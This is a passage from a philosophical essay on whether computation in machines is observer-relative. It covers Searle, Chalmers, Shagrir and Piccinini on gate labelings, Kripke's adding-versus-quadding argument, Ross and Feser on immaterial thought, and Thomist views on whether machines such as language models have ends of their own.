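The ambiguity also affects larger circuits. The philosopher Ned Block describes one that adds two binary digits. It feeds both digits to an AND gate, which gives the left digit of the answer, and to a second gate, which gives the right digit by outputting 1 when exactly one input is 1. If 5 volts means 1, two inputs at 5 volts produce 10, which is binary for 2. If the labels are swapped so that 5 volts means 0, the same voltages represent two zeros as inputs and 01 as the answer, so 0 and 0 give 1. Similarly, 0 and 1 give 2, and 1 and 1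 give 3. With the labels swapped, the circuit therefore computes x + y + 1 instead of x + y.

More recent restrictions on mapping do not remove the ambiguity either. In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini proposed that a physical state must reveal no more about the course of the computation than the digit paired with it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock warming in the sun. Suppose someone pairs the rock's successive temperatures with 0, 1, 0 and 1. The rock fails the requirement because its exact temperature would tell us how far along the sequence it was, while the digit "0" alone would not. In the 5-volt device, however, each voltage corresponds to one digit on either reading, so both readings meet the requirement.

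Chalmers can accept all this. He grants that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense, because most systems implement several computations and we choose which to talk about. But whether a system implements a particular computation is still a matter of fact, so nobody can make the 5-volt device add a column of figures by reinterpreting it.

Suppose the device's inputs come from the two doors of a car, with 5 volts for closed and 0 for open, and its output controls the light inside, with 5 volts keeping it off. Someone who reads 5 volts as 1 will say that the light is off when the first door *and* the second are closed. Someone who reads 5 volts as 0 will say that the light is on when the first door *or* the second is open. Both sentences describe the same behavior of the light.

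### Grouping and labeling

Oron Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives an example that is harder to dismiss as two names for one thing. His device has three voltage ranges, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count high as 1 and medium and low as 0, the device computes AND. If we count high and medium as 1 and low as 0, it computes OR. The two readings group the voltages differently, since medium is grouped with low in the first and with high in the second.

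Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate the problem of how to group physical states into types from the problem of how to interpret those types. The 5-volt device raises only the problem of interpretation. Gualtiero Piccinini, who has developed one of the main alternatives to Searle's view, thinks this problem is unimportant. In a passage quoted in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, he calls relabeling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that makes no difference to how the system works. He takes the grouping problem more seriously.

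We can describe the 5-volt device without choosing labels by calling the two voltages X and Y and saying that the output is X when both inputs are X, and Y otherwise. The same description would fit a device that used water pressure. Dimitri Coelho Mollo recommends identifying computations by such patterns. For the device with three voltage ranges, the pattern would have three types of state. Egan similarly says in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that once we specify how the three-range device responds to different voltages, its computational description is fully determinate.

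A drawback of Coelho Mollo's view is that we can no longer say without qualification that a device computes AND. Shagrir objects that the view makes it too hard for two machines to perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all do their job by computing AND, and someone later discovers that a few respond to three ranges of voltage rather than two. On Coelho Mollo's view, those few have never performed the same computation as the rest. Shagrir thinks engineers would ignore the extra range if it made no difference to the sensors' job. That seems right about engineering practice, but it makes whether the sensors perform the same computation depend on what their job is.

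### Piccinini and the functions of machines

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism that has the function of processing its states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they consist of. A rock does not compute because it has no function, and a stomach does not compute because its function, digesting food, requires particular chemicals. The definition does not involve meaning, since Piccinini separates what a system computes from what it represents.

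Piccinini's account also explains how a computer can make a mistake. If a calculator with a damaged circuit gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, we want to say that it has failed to add. On a purely causal account, it has successfully computed some other mathematical function. Piccinini can say that the calculator's function is to add and that it has failed to do so.

But anything with a function in this sense is for something, and Searle's opponents had hoped to explain computation without purposes or users. Piccinini calls these functions teleological. Maley and Piccinini's *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms* describes them as stable contributions to the goals of organisms, and applies the same account to the parts of living things and the artifacts that organisms make. Piccinini's chapter *Functional Mechanisms* counts survival, development, reproduction and helping as biological goals,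 and also allows nonbiological goals if an organism pursues them.

So Piccinini brings ends back in, but he locates them in organisms. A visual system has the function of computing because its computing helps the animal. A laptop has that function because it helps its owner reach the owner's goals, such as doing the accounts. Piccinini is not a Thomist, but this is very close to the Thomist view that a machine serves only ends imposed on it.

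This account does not support Searle's claim as he states it. Whether a laptop helps its owner with bookkeeping is a fact about the laptop and the owner, and it can help an owner who knows nothing about voltages. On this account, computing in machines depends on users, but not on anyone interpreting physical states as symbols. It also treats brains and machines differently where Searle does not, because an animal's brain serves the animal's own goals.

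If the robot colony's designers were dead and no other organism benefited from it, its circuits would contribute to no organism's goals. By Piccinini's definition, they would presumably have stopped computing, although every voltage behaved as before. This result is awkward for Piccinini, who, Shagrir reports, rejects theories that base functions on a thing's history because he thinks computing should depend on what the system can do now. He could avoid the result by counting the colony as an organism, but then the colony would have goals of its own.

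Other philosophers doubt that computation can be defined so largely by function. Shagrir points out that a stomach, described abstractly enough, also follows rules that do not depend on its chemistry, and that some of these patterns may help keep the animal alive. Piccinini would then need to explain why the stomach does not compute. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a tension in the account, because we identify computations without regard to physical material, while functions depend on it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, agrees that functions ultimately depend on goals, but argues against attempts to reduce goal-directedness to anything else. If he is right, Piccinini has explained computation in terms of an irreducible goal-directedness that Aristotelians already accept.

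### Shagrir's appeal to content

Shagrir thinks that a system's content, meaning what it represents, determines what it computes. Suppose a device with three voltage ranges sorts fruit. A low output represents an apple, and a medium or high output represents an orange. Because medium and high outputs have the same content, we group them together, and on this grouping the device computes OR. If we moved the device to a place where medium outputs represented apples, it would compute AND, with no change to its circuits.

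Piccinini replies that we can find the right grouping by looking at what the device is connected to. If its output controls a robot arm that moves only when the voltage is high, medium belongs with low. Shagrir answers that the arm may turn out to move a little at medium voltage and a lot at high voltage. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which is the original problem again. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, also avoid appealing to content, but they use functions that depend on more distant effects. This might distinguish an arm that reaches the fruit from one that stops short, but in Shagrir's view nobody has yet shown that such functions settle every case.

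Content does not fully determine what the fruit sorter computes. If low means apple and the rest mean orange, that settles how to group the voltages, but not whether orange is 1 or 0. With the same content, the device computes OR if orange is 1 and AND if apple is 1. Only content that assigned numbers or truth values to the voltages would decide between them. For nearly every purpose the choice wouldn't matter, because the fruit would end up in the same boxes.

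Even where content settles what a machine computes, Searle can ask where the content came from. If the low voltage represents apples only because the designers decided that it would, the computation still depends on an observer. Some philosophers believe that a state can represent something without anyone's decision, for example because it reliably correlates with apples. Shagrir's argument is compatible with either view. On his account, therefore, whether machine computation is observer-relative depends on which theory of meaning is correct, and the fact that computation involves symbols does not settle the question.

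### What depends on an observer

The causal structure of a machine does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The 5-volt device would respond to its inputs the same way if no one had ever thought of AND or OR, and so would the far more complicated circuits that run a language model. Whether a machine meets Chalmers's definition depends only on this structure, so which abstract patterns it has is also independent of observers. Searle concedes something close to this when he says that scientists could discover a pattern in the brain that matched a text editor. His remaining disagreement with Chalmers is partly about whether the word "computation" applies to the pattern itself or only to a pattern that someone uses.

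Which function a machine computes depends partly on an observer, who chooses among the few functions that the machine's causal structure allows. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude in *The indeterminacy of computation* that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes. But the dynamics do rule out nearly all the candidates. The 5-volt device computes AND on one labeling and OR on the other. It also computes the negations of both if we label inputs and outputs by different conventions. No consistent assignment of 0 and 1 to its voltages makes it compute exclusive or, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

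The meaning of the digits is much less fixed. *Philosophy of AI (2025)*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, repeats Searle's remark that computation is in the eye of the beholder and gives the example of switches in the state 1010110. By current conventions, this state can stand for the letter V, the number 86, a shade of gray or a shade of green, and the switches alone don't determine which. When a language model's output appears on a screen as a V, the computer's other circuits produce that shape and would do so even if no one could read, but the shape is a letter only because people use the alphabet.

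Searle also says that programs have no causal powers of their own. Someone might explain that pressing a key moved the cursor because the computer is running one editor and not another. Searle thinks this causal-sounding explanation refers to the hardware and to the programmer's intentions. Chalmers's definition allows a simpler answer, that naming the program is a short way of describing how the hardware would respond to each key. That description can be true, and can explain why the cursor moved, without the program being an extra cause.

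*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, a more recent essay, argues that thinking is not computation. It claims that if a computer could have one mind, it would have many at once, all unaware of each other, because its states support many interpretations. This is persuasive only if each interpretation counts as a separate computation. The distinction between patterns and labels matters here too, because if swapping the labels only gives a new description of the same computation, it gives no reason to count a second mind. The essay notes that Chalmers and others use a different notion of implementation from the one it assumes.

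For the Thomist, premise 4 is true of labels and meanings but not of causal patterns, which weakens its use against the chess program. The rules of a human game determine which arrangements of pieces count as a win. But the machine tends to make moves that lead to such arrangements, over a huge range of possible replies, and this tendency does not depend on an observer. Someone who thinks the machine has the end of winning can restate the claim in terms of this tendency, without mentioning symbols or code, and Searle's argument does not answer the restated claim. To deny that the tendency is an end of the machine's own, the Thomist must return to the claim that the machine is not a substance, or find some other difference between its tendencies and those of a vine.

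## Why Feser allows computation in nature but not in machines

Feser's 2016 paper *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* defends computational descriptions of genomes and brains by arguing that nature contains forms and ends. The same defense does not work for machines, because on his view they have no ends of their own.

### The argument of the 2016 paper

Feser (2016), in *Aristotle, Searle, and computation in Nova et Vetera*, reprints the paper's opening paragraphs, which set up a puzzle. He thinks that Searle's naturalist critics have not refuted, and cannot refute, the claim that computation is observer-relative. But he also thinks that computational descriptions pick out what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns" in nature. If biologists merely projected programs onto cells, as stargazers project a hunter onto the stars of Orion, it would be hard to see why those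 programs explain so much.

Feser solves this by rejecting an assumption that Searle shares with these critics, that matter has no forms or ends. He says that computational ideas essentially repeat the formal and final causes that Galileo, Descartes and Boyle thought they had removed from science. Roughly, a program is a pattern that different pieces of matter can share, much as many vines share the form of a liana, and an algorithm is a procedure for reaching a result. Some of the supporting detail appears in *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, where a critic quotes the paper and answers it sentence by sentence. In one quotation Feser cites John Mayfield's remark that the instructions in an algorithm are "goal-oriented". In another he connects the difference between software and hardware with the difference between bugs and features, since something is a bug only if it gets in the way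 of what a program is for.

Feser (2009) had already argued that words such as "software", "information" and "algorithm" presuppose that one thing is directed at another. A materialist who uses them to explain how thoughts can be about things therefore assumes what needs explaining.

Searle's objection therefore stands only if nature has no forms or ends, and Feser believes it has both. The critic calls this a false dilemma. In the lambda calculus, a formal system for defining computation, symbols are just objects that differ from one another. Nature is full of such objects, including positive and negative charges. On this view, computation needs neither meanings nor purposes. Chalmers's definition of implementation is a more careful version of the same idea. Feser answers that Searle can grant that a computation requires the right physical structure and still deny that the structure is enough.

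It is less clear whether Feser thinks that nature literally computes. His stated thesis is that if there is truth in computational approaches, only a broadly Aristotelian view of nature can make sense of it. In a 2017 blog post, he says more bluntly that anyone who thinks the brain, the genome or the universe is a kind of computer is "really an Aristotelian", but this is also a claim about what that belief commits someone to. A reader's comment beneath the post contains a stronger passage, apparently from the paper, which says there are good arguments that computation is intrinsic to the natural world.

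These statements are consistent if "computation" is a modern name for something Aristotelians already recognized. A genome really has an organization and a tendency toward certain results, and biologists describe these as a program. Whether it also literally computes depends on whether computing requires anything more, such as symbols that somebody reads.

### A genome and a laptop

A cell makes hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, by copying a stretch of DNA into RNA and reading the copy three letters at a time. Each group of three specifies one of the protein's building blocks or marks where to stop. A laptop that reads a file and prints a document also goes through a series of states, each causing the next.

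Feser distinguishes the cell's activity from the laptop's by whose ends each serves. The cell's activity helps keep alive an animal that needs oxygen, while the laptop's helps produce whatever its owner wants printed. According to the quotations in *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, he grants Searle that something chair-like or symbol-like produced by evolution would not necessarily be a chair or a symbol. The Aristotelian reply is that a gene does not need anyone to use it as a symbol, because it already tends toward a particular protein. Calling the genome a program does not imply a programmer, just as saying what a vine's roots are for does not imply a designer.

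Natural ends also provide a standard for errors. One changed letter in a hemoglobin gene causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit the change from both parents. The chemistry follows the same laws with either letter, so calling the change a defect is a claim about what blood is for. But people with only one changed copy have some protection against malaria, so a Thomist has to judge the change by the good of the whole organism in its surroundings rather than simply by comparison with the usual sequence.

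Engineers can also store text files in synthetic DNA and read them back with a sequencing machine. The stored text and the gene are both DNA, and each contains a sequence that something reads. Yet by Feser's principles the text would have only the meaning that people give it. On those principles, then, the gene has an end of its own because it belongs to a living substance, not because of its chemistry or code-like structure.

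This is premise 1 again, together with the premise that only a substance has intrinsic ends as a whole. Feser more or less confirms this in another quotation in the *Notes*, where he says that being a computer is observer-relative because computers are artifacts and not a "natural kind". The 2016 paper therefore adds no separate reason for denying that machines compute in their own right. If a self-maintaining robot colony were a substance, Feser's defense of computation in genomes would apply to the colony's circuits too.

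A naturalist can also try to explain the gene without intrinsic ends. Kreider (2025), in *There is no paradox of evolution*, argues against Feser that reproduction is just "selected-for replicability", so natural selection can account for it without irreducible purposes. If a similar account worked for genes, a genome would still differ from a laptop, but because of its evolutionary history rather than intrinsic ends. Feser's doubt that selection can provide such explanations rests on an argument about arithmetic.

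### Adding and "quadding"

The American philosopher Saul Kripke presented the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added any number as high as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

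| Numbers | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every answer you have ever given fits both functions. Remembering that you said "I mean plus, not quus" would not help, since the skeptic will ask what you meant by those words. If you have added larger numbers, the skeptic can choose a higher threshold, because there will always be numbers you have never added.

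Kripke applied the idea to computers in unpublished lectures in the early 1980s. The philosopher Jeff Buechner reconstructed the argument from a transcript and tape recordings, and Feser follows that reconstruction in *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012). A calculator that had never handled a number as high as 57 and then gave 5 for 68 + 57 would be broken if it were an adding machine. If it were a quadding machine, it would be working correctly, and 125 would have been the malfunction. We can ask the designer which it is, but the calculator's past outputs fit both answers. Feser adds that no real machine runs its program perfectly, because gears stick and components melt, but even a melted component is working correctly relative to a strange enough program.

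Several of Feser's readers, some of them programmers, replied that we could open the machine and see whether it adds or quadds. A quadding machine needs a circuit that checks whether either number has reached 57, and an ordinary adding circuit has no such part. Buechner answers that we cannot appeal to what the machine would have done had it not malfunctioned, because that assumes we already know what it was supposed to do. But without assuming anything about its purpose, an engineer can use physics to work out what the circuit in its present condition, faulty or sound, would do if someone entered 68 and 57.

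Because every machine has limited storage, inspecting its wiring does not always settle whether a result is a mistake. A simple eight-bit register can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. If it adds 200 and 100 and discards whatever does not fit, the result is 44, which is 300 minus 256. In a payroll program, this error could cost someone their wages. In a checksum, a short number that lets a computer detect damaged data, programmers may rely on the total wrapping around in this way. The wiring and voltages can be identical in both cases, and 44 is a mistake only if somebody wanted 300. The philosopher Philip Goff makes a similar point in *Can Calculators Add?* (2021) about a calculator that cannot handle numbers above 100.

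Kripke's argument gives good reason to think that a machine's physics does not determine which function it is *supposed* to compute over infinitely many numbers, or which of its outputs are errors. It does not show that there is no fact about what the machine will do. The same applies to language models. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed if its job is to inform people, but it may have succeeded if its job is only to continue a text plausibly. We can't learn which job it has from its stored weights.

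Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines the ordinary idea of a computer. Buechner thinks it threatens the definition of computers as machines that perform physical computations (*Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, 2018). Stabler had argued that the standard account of physical computation can meet Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular (*Kripke on functionalism and automata*, 1987).

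If the brain is a computer, something must determine which program it is running, and Feser considers several possibilities. Natural selection can't determine this, because for any program that helped our ancestors survive, another would have helped them equally. Someone whose brain quadded instead of adding, with a threshold higher than any number they ever encountered, would have had as many children. God might be the brain's programmer, but then the meanings of our thoughts would be in God's mind and not in ours, just as the meaning of a sentence is in its writer and not in the ink. The remaining possibility is a purpose within nature. Buechner is unsympathetic to this idea, but Feser says an Aristotelian must take it seriously.

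### From adding to an immaterial intellect

James Ross, an American philosopher in the Aristotelian tradition, used Kripke's case for a different purpose. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, distinguishes the "minimal and modest" project of explaining animal cognition biologically from the bolder one of explaining human thought in physical terms. He thinks the bolder project has hit a wall, at least for thinking with formal features such as logical validity. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, puts Ross's argument in three lines:

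1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

A thought is determinate if there is a fact about exactly what its content is, for example that it is addition and not quaddition. This sense of "determinate" is unrelated to determinism or quantum physics.

Kripke's skeptic thinks that people don't really add any more than calculators do. Ross treats people differently because he thinks the skeptic's position defeats itself. To deny that anyone ever really adds, the skeptic must know exactly what adding is. And if nobody ever really follows *modus ponens* (the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q") or any other valid rule, then nobody, including the skeptic, has ever given a valid argument. Feser (2013) adds in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* that natural science depends on mathematics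 and logic, so a philosopher who doubts determinate thought in the name of science undermines the science as well.

Feser thinks mental images are as ambiguous as spoken words, and he counts them as material, but he denies that concepts are ambiguous. A mental picture of a figure with 1,000 sides looks just like a picture of a circle, yet we understand how such a figure differs from a circle, or from a figure with 1,002 sides. He concludes that a concept, unlike an image or an inner word with a meaning attached, has no nature apart from being about what it is about, so the skeptic cannot separate it from its meaning and ask what else it might have meant. Kripke had called this kind of move "desperate" because it makes meaning something a mysterious state, but Feser replies that a mystery is better than an incoherence.

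Pasnau has accused Aquinas of a fallacy in a related argument, and the charge might seem to apply to Ross. A thought about something immaterial need not be immaterial, just as a thought about a red sports car need not be red. Feser answers that Ross takes the thinking itself to be determinate, like the rule it follows, rather than inferring what the thought is like from its object. That reply removes the fallacy but makes the argument depend more on line 2, because someone can accept that thinking is determinate and still say that it is a physical process.

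### Dillard's objections

Peter Dillard criticized Ross in 2011 and replied to Feser's defense in 2014. His central objection is that Kripke's case shows only that we cannot tell from the physical facts what someone means, not that those facts leave the meaning open.

Dillard's most useful example is mitosis, in which a cell nucleus divides into two nuclei with the same chromosomes as the original. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for some enormous number of divisions and then yields entirely different chromosomes. Every observed division fits both. But nobody concludes that there is no fact about which process a cell is undergoing, or that something nonphysical must be involved.

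Feser grants, at least for the sake of argument, that mitosis is physical even though it does not reduce to lower-level physical facts. Aristotelians say the same about dogs and trees. He objects that Ross argues from the exact *content* of thought, and mitosis has no content. The difference is real, but the example still helps Dillard. If a cell's nature makes it a fact that the cell is undergoing mitosis, then a material nature can rule out at least one quus-type rival. Ross then needs a special reason why material natures cannot do the same for content.

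Feser had offered a reason in 2013, when he answered Dillard's point that a match tends specifically toward flame. He says that a thing can be directed at something and still be vague, as ambiguous words are. He borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, in which dogs have evolved a brain state that helps them find meat. A dog would be just as satisfied with canned meat, or with a vegetable imitation that tastes and smells the same, so nothing makes the brain state stand for meat rather than for whatever tastes like meat. Ross compared physical processes to doors, which are nearly but never perfectly rectangular.

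Dillard also suggests giving up line 1. A naturalist could say that people count as adding as long as their answers don't provoke blank stares and rolled eyes, which Dillard, following Quine, calls "bizarreness reactions". Feser replies that logic students find it bizarre to argue "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore the sky is blue", though the argument is valid. Many will accept "Rain makes the streets wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining", which is invalid. A blank stare also needs interpreting, so the skeptic can ask what it means. Feser clearly has the stronger argument on this point.

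Dillard's remaining worry is that if thoughts are immaterial, we could never know what other people are thinking. Feser replies this is the old problem of other minds, and that materialists face it too. The objection is especially awkward for Dillard to raise, because he has just said that physical facts might fix a meaning we cannot discover from them.

### What exempts brains

Feser argues against machine intelligence on the ground that algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. Neurons also seem to respond only to physical properties. A neuron fires when enough charged particles cross its membrane, and the channels that let them through open in response to a voltage or a molecule of the right shape. No channel opens because of what the word "love" means. If responding only to physical properties is incompatible with understanding, then neurons do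 not understand anything either.

Feser says that neural processes are normally necessary for human thought but never sufficient. He suggests treating them as the material cause of a single event whose formal cause is the activity of the intellect. The English sentence "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition, so the proposition is not identical with either set of marks, but smudging the ink can still destroy the message. In the same way, he thinks, brain damage can prevent someone from thinking even though the thought is more than a brain state. Aquinas had already observed that an injury to a bodily organ can stop a person from understanding things they knew before.

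Human beings are therefore exempt from Feser's argument about symbols because of their immaterial intellect, not because of anything about neurons. Dogs need a different exemption, because Feser thinks they have no concepts but really do see and want their food, and he regards this seeing and wanting as entirely material. A dog's neurons respond only to physical properties, as a robot dog's processor does. The Thomist can distinguish the real dog from the robot only by saying that the real dog is a living substance whose own nature directs its perceptions and desires at things, so the argument again depends on premise 1.

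An Aristotelian might extend the dog's exemption to human thought. Vincent Torley, commenting on Feser's 2017 post, points out that brains have natural ends and computers do not. Something in a brain might therefore settle whether it is adding or quadding, even if nothing in a computer does. One of Feser's footnotes gives this suggestion some support. Brian Leftow had proposed that a person's surroundings might fix what their brain states mean. Feser replies that the brain and its surroundings together are like one large adding machine, but he concedes in the note that a brain or a human being on its own is not comparable to a computer in every relevant respect, because the parts of a living thing have an organic relation to one another.

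Feser can still say that natural ends are too coarse to pick out addition, as Putnam's example of the dog suggests. But a dog's life does not depend on the difference between meat and a perfect imitation, whereas Thomists define a human being as a *rational* animal, so reasoning correctly is one of its natural ends. Feser could add that material things only approximate ideal functions, but no heart pumps perfectly, and he still holds that hearts are for pumping. A thing can have an exact standard by nature and still fall short of it, which is how we distinguish a sick heart from one with a different purpose. This seems to be the weakest step in Ross's argument for anyone who already believes in natural ends.

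If the step fails, a Thomist can still deny that machines think, but on the grounds that machines have no natural ends rather than that thought is immaterial.

### The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They informally defined general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs both breadth (ability in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). By this definition, a calculator has only "narrow" intelligence.

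In his reply that February, Feser says that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence. He also calls it too broad to prove that AI is intelligent, because a clever imitation would satisfy it, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove that he hasn't dug up pyrite. Finally, he thinks that ability in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but does not constitute it. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

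The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer. Chen and colleagues can list the tasks they have in mind, as they partly do, without using the word "intelligence". This would define intelligence by performance, and Feser's complaint about imitation would still apply. But his own definition does not settle whether a machine is intelligent either. A system that writes a long proof appears to reason from one proposition to another, and Feser needs an argument about how the system works to show that it does not.

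His argument is Searle's point about syntax (the form of symbols) and semantics (their meaning). The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program sensitive only to the letters can produce the kind of thing a person would write. Feser says people can often "trip up" AI programs and expose their lack of understanding because the match is imperfect. More data might remove these failures, but Feser thinks that would only improve the imitation, as new tricks improve a stage magician's illusions. He says the claim that AI is "mere simulation" is a "conceptual point" about the methods AI uses, not one hypothesis competing with others to explain the evidence.

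The comparison with magic depends on our already knowing that sleight of hand involves nothing supernatural. To apply it to AI, we would need to know equally well which methods can produce understanding. Neurons show how hard that is to know, since each one is no more sensitive to meaning than a transistor. Feser's answer is the immaterial intellect, but he does not argue for it in the post and instead refers readers to *Immortal Souls*. He also says that computer architectures are designed to achieve only imitation. But by his own account of dogs and laboratory-made water, a thing's origin does not decide what it is, so the designers' aims alone cannot settle the matter.

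The post does not appeal to immanent causation or accidental forms, so someone who rejects all of Aristotle's metaphysics could accept every step of its argument. The argument therefore bears only on whether machines understand, not on whether they have ends of their own.

### Whether a machine's proofs count as evidence

Commenters on Feser's post disagreed about whether anything a machine did could be evidence against his view. One assumed he was predicting that AI would never make revolutionary mathematical discoveries without human aid, and noted that this prediction could turn out false. Another replied that Feser's point is about what a machine understands, however well it performs.

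Suppose an AI system proves a famous conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have failed to prove for generations, and writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If Feser's point is purely conceptual, such a proof would not refute it, and he never said that a simulation could not do original mathematics. A formal proof may even be the kind of result that best fits his view. Lean checks whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules about the form of expressions, which does not require any idea of what a prime number is. The people who read the theorem know that it is about primes. Finding the proof is harder to describe this way, because the rules allow endless useless steps and something has to select the useful ones. But Feser can say that training produces a mechanism that selects well without understanding what it selects.

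A proof of this kind would create a problem for Feser's remark about tripping programs up. If a program's mistakes are evidence that it does not understand, then solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations would be some evidence that it does. If successes are irrelevant because the point is conceptual, so are mistakes, and he should drop the remark. People also make mistakes that reveal a poor grasp of a subject, and nobody infers from them that human beings in general understand nothing.

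It would also affect one of Ross's reasons for line 1. Ross argued that if our thinking only approximated *modus ponens*, none of our arguments would be valid. By his standards the AI system and Lean could only approximate it, since both run on physical machines, yet the proof would be valid. Dillard had similarly said that whether one sentence of a formal language follows from another has nothing to do with facts about anyone's thinking. Feser replied that the real question is whether *our* thoughts, if they were material, could make contact with those logical facts. He could add that the lines of the proof express propositions only because people have given Lean's symbols a meaning. That would preserve the claim that somebody must think determinately for the proof to be about anything. But a process need not be determinate in Ross's sense to produce valid reasoning reliably, so the validity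 of our own arguments is not enough to show that the thinking behind them is determinate.

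## Where a machine's ends come from

The symbols in a computer-checked proof have meaning because mathematicians gave it to them. Thomists think the goals of machines work in much the same way, and that a machine is for something only because people built it or use it for that purpose. This last step of the argument goes further than saying that machines have no intrinsic ends, because a machine with no end of its own might have one that people gave it or no end at all.

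### Feser's three-way comparison

Most of the material for this step comes from Feser's 2023 essay. He matches the Aristotelian distinction between substances, artifacts and aggregates with Searle's distinction between intrinsic, derived and "as-if" intentionality.

| Physical thing | Example | Its directedness | Matching intentionality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | A living vine | Built in | Intrinsic | The thought that it will rain |
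| Artifact | Tarzan's hammock | Borrowed from a mind | Derived | The sentence "It will rain" |
| Aggregate | A tangle of dead vines that holds back water | Only apparent | As-if | Dark clouds that "mean" rain |

People infer rain from dark clouds because they know the two go together. The meaning is in the people, not the clouds, so clouds do not mean rain in the way a sentence does. Feser thinks the distinction between natural and imposed ends matches the one between original and derived meaning, because ends and meanings are both kinds of directedness. A vine is directed toward the canopy and a thought toward whatever it is about, though only the thought's directedness is mental.

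Feser argued against Kripke's skeptic that a concept is nothing apart from its content, so thoughts need no outside source of meaning. John Poinsot, a seventeenth-century Scholastic, had contrasted signs that are nothing apart from their content with written words, which are ink marks as well as signs. Feser also holds that intrinsic directedness comes first, since a sentence can get its meaning only from something that already has meaning.

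He puts computers in the same category as hammocks and sentences. Some machines fit there easily. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. If someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the device works exactly as before, but its function is now to detect Panamanian coins. Accepting an American quarter used to be correct and is now a mistake. Koons says that a dishwasher's purpose depends on the intentions of both its designer and its user, and the drinks machine suggests that when these differ, the user's intentions can override the designer's.

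Other machines fit the comparison with written words less well. If English speakers began to use the word "rain" for snow, the ink in a sentence containing that word would stay the same but mean something else, because ink has no tendency toward its meaning. If the owner of a chess program began to use it only to warm a cold room, its assigned purpose would change too, but it would still find moves that lead to checkmate. A machine can therefore have a physical tendency that does not change with its assigned purpose.

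A thing can have an intrinsic end even when someone imposes another on it, as with the dairy cow above. A commenter on Feser's essay makes the same point with the example of someone who polishes shoes with a cat.

### The arrow, the clock and the timbers

Aquinas thinks that a mind directs stones, vines and dogs to their ends, so having a designer is not enough to make a machine's ends borrowed. He explains this direction with examples of things that people make or launch.

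In *The Governance of Things in General*, a question of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that most natural things cannot act for a goal because they know of none. He answers that something else can direct a thing toward a goal it does not know, as an archer directs an arrow. He also considers the objection that the main parts of the world need no governor because they behave as they do by necessity, and replies that this necessity itself comes from God, much as the arrow's course comes from the archer. But a creature receives its nature from God, while what a human being impresses on natural things beyond their natures "involves violence".

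"Violence" here is a technical term for motion that comes from outside a thing and to which the thing's own nature contributes nothing. An arrow's wood and iron tend to fall, but the archer makes them fly at a target. On Aquinas's view, a falling stone also owes its direction to a mind, but falling is part of the stone's nature, whereas flying at targets is not part of the nature of wood and iron.

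Most machines do less violence to their materials than a bow does. An engineer who wires a circuit relies on copper's tendency to conduct, and nothing in a laptop makes the copper act against its nature. If a laptop resembles the arrow, it must be because copper and silicon do not naturally tend toward the laptop's overall result, such as a printed page.

Aquinas mentions clocks while discussing whether animals make choices. In the translation given in New Advent's *Choice, which is an act of the will*, he considers a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads. The hound sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas denies that it reasons. He says that when reason sets something in motion, the order of reason shows in the movement even if the thing moved has no reason. His examples are an arrow, which flies straight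 as if it could aim, and clocks and other engines. He adds that all natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art.

A Thomist could say the same of language models, that their output looks reasoned because reason went into building them and into the text they learned from. But Aquinas gives this explanation for the hound's behavior as well as the clock's, and the hound has ends of its own. So his comparison bears on whether a machine reasons but doesn't settle whether it has ends.

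Aquinas's evidence that animals do not choose is that all animals of the same nature act in the same way. This evidence is harder to apply to machines. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, usually because the program picks at random among the likely next tokens. A Thomist therefore needs some other sign that choice is absent, even though random variation is not choice.

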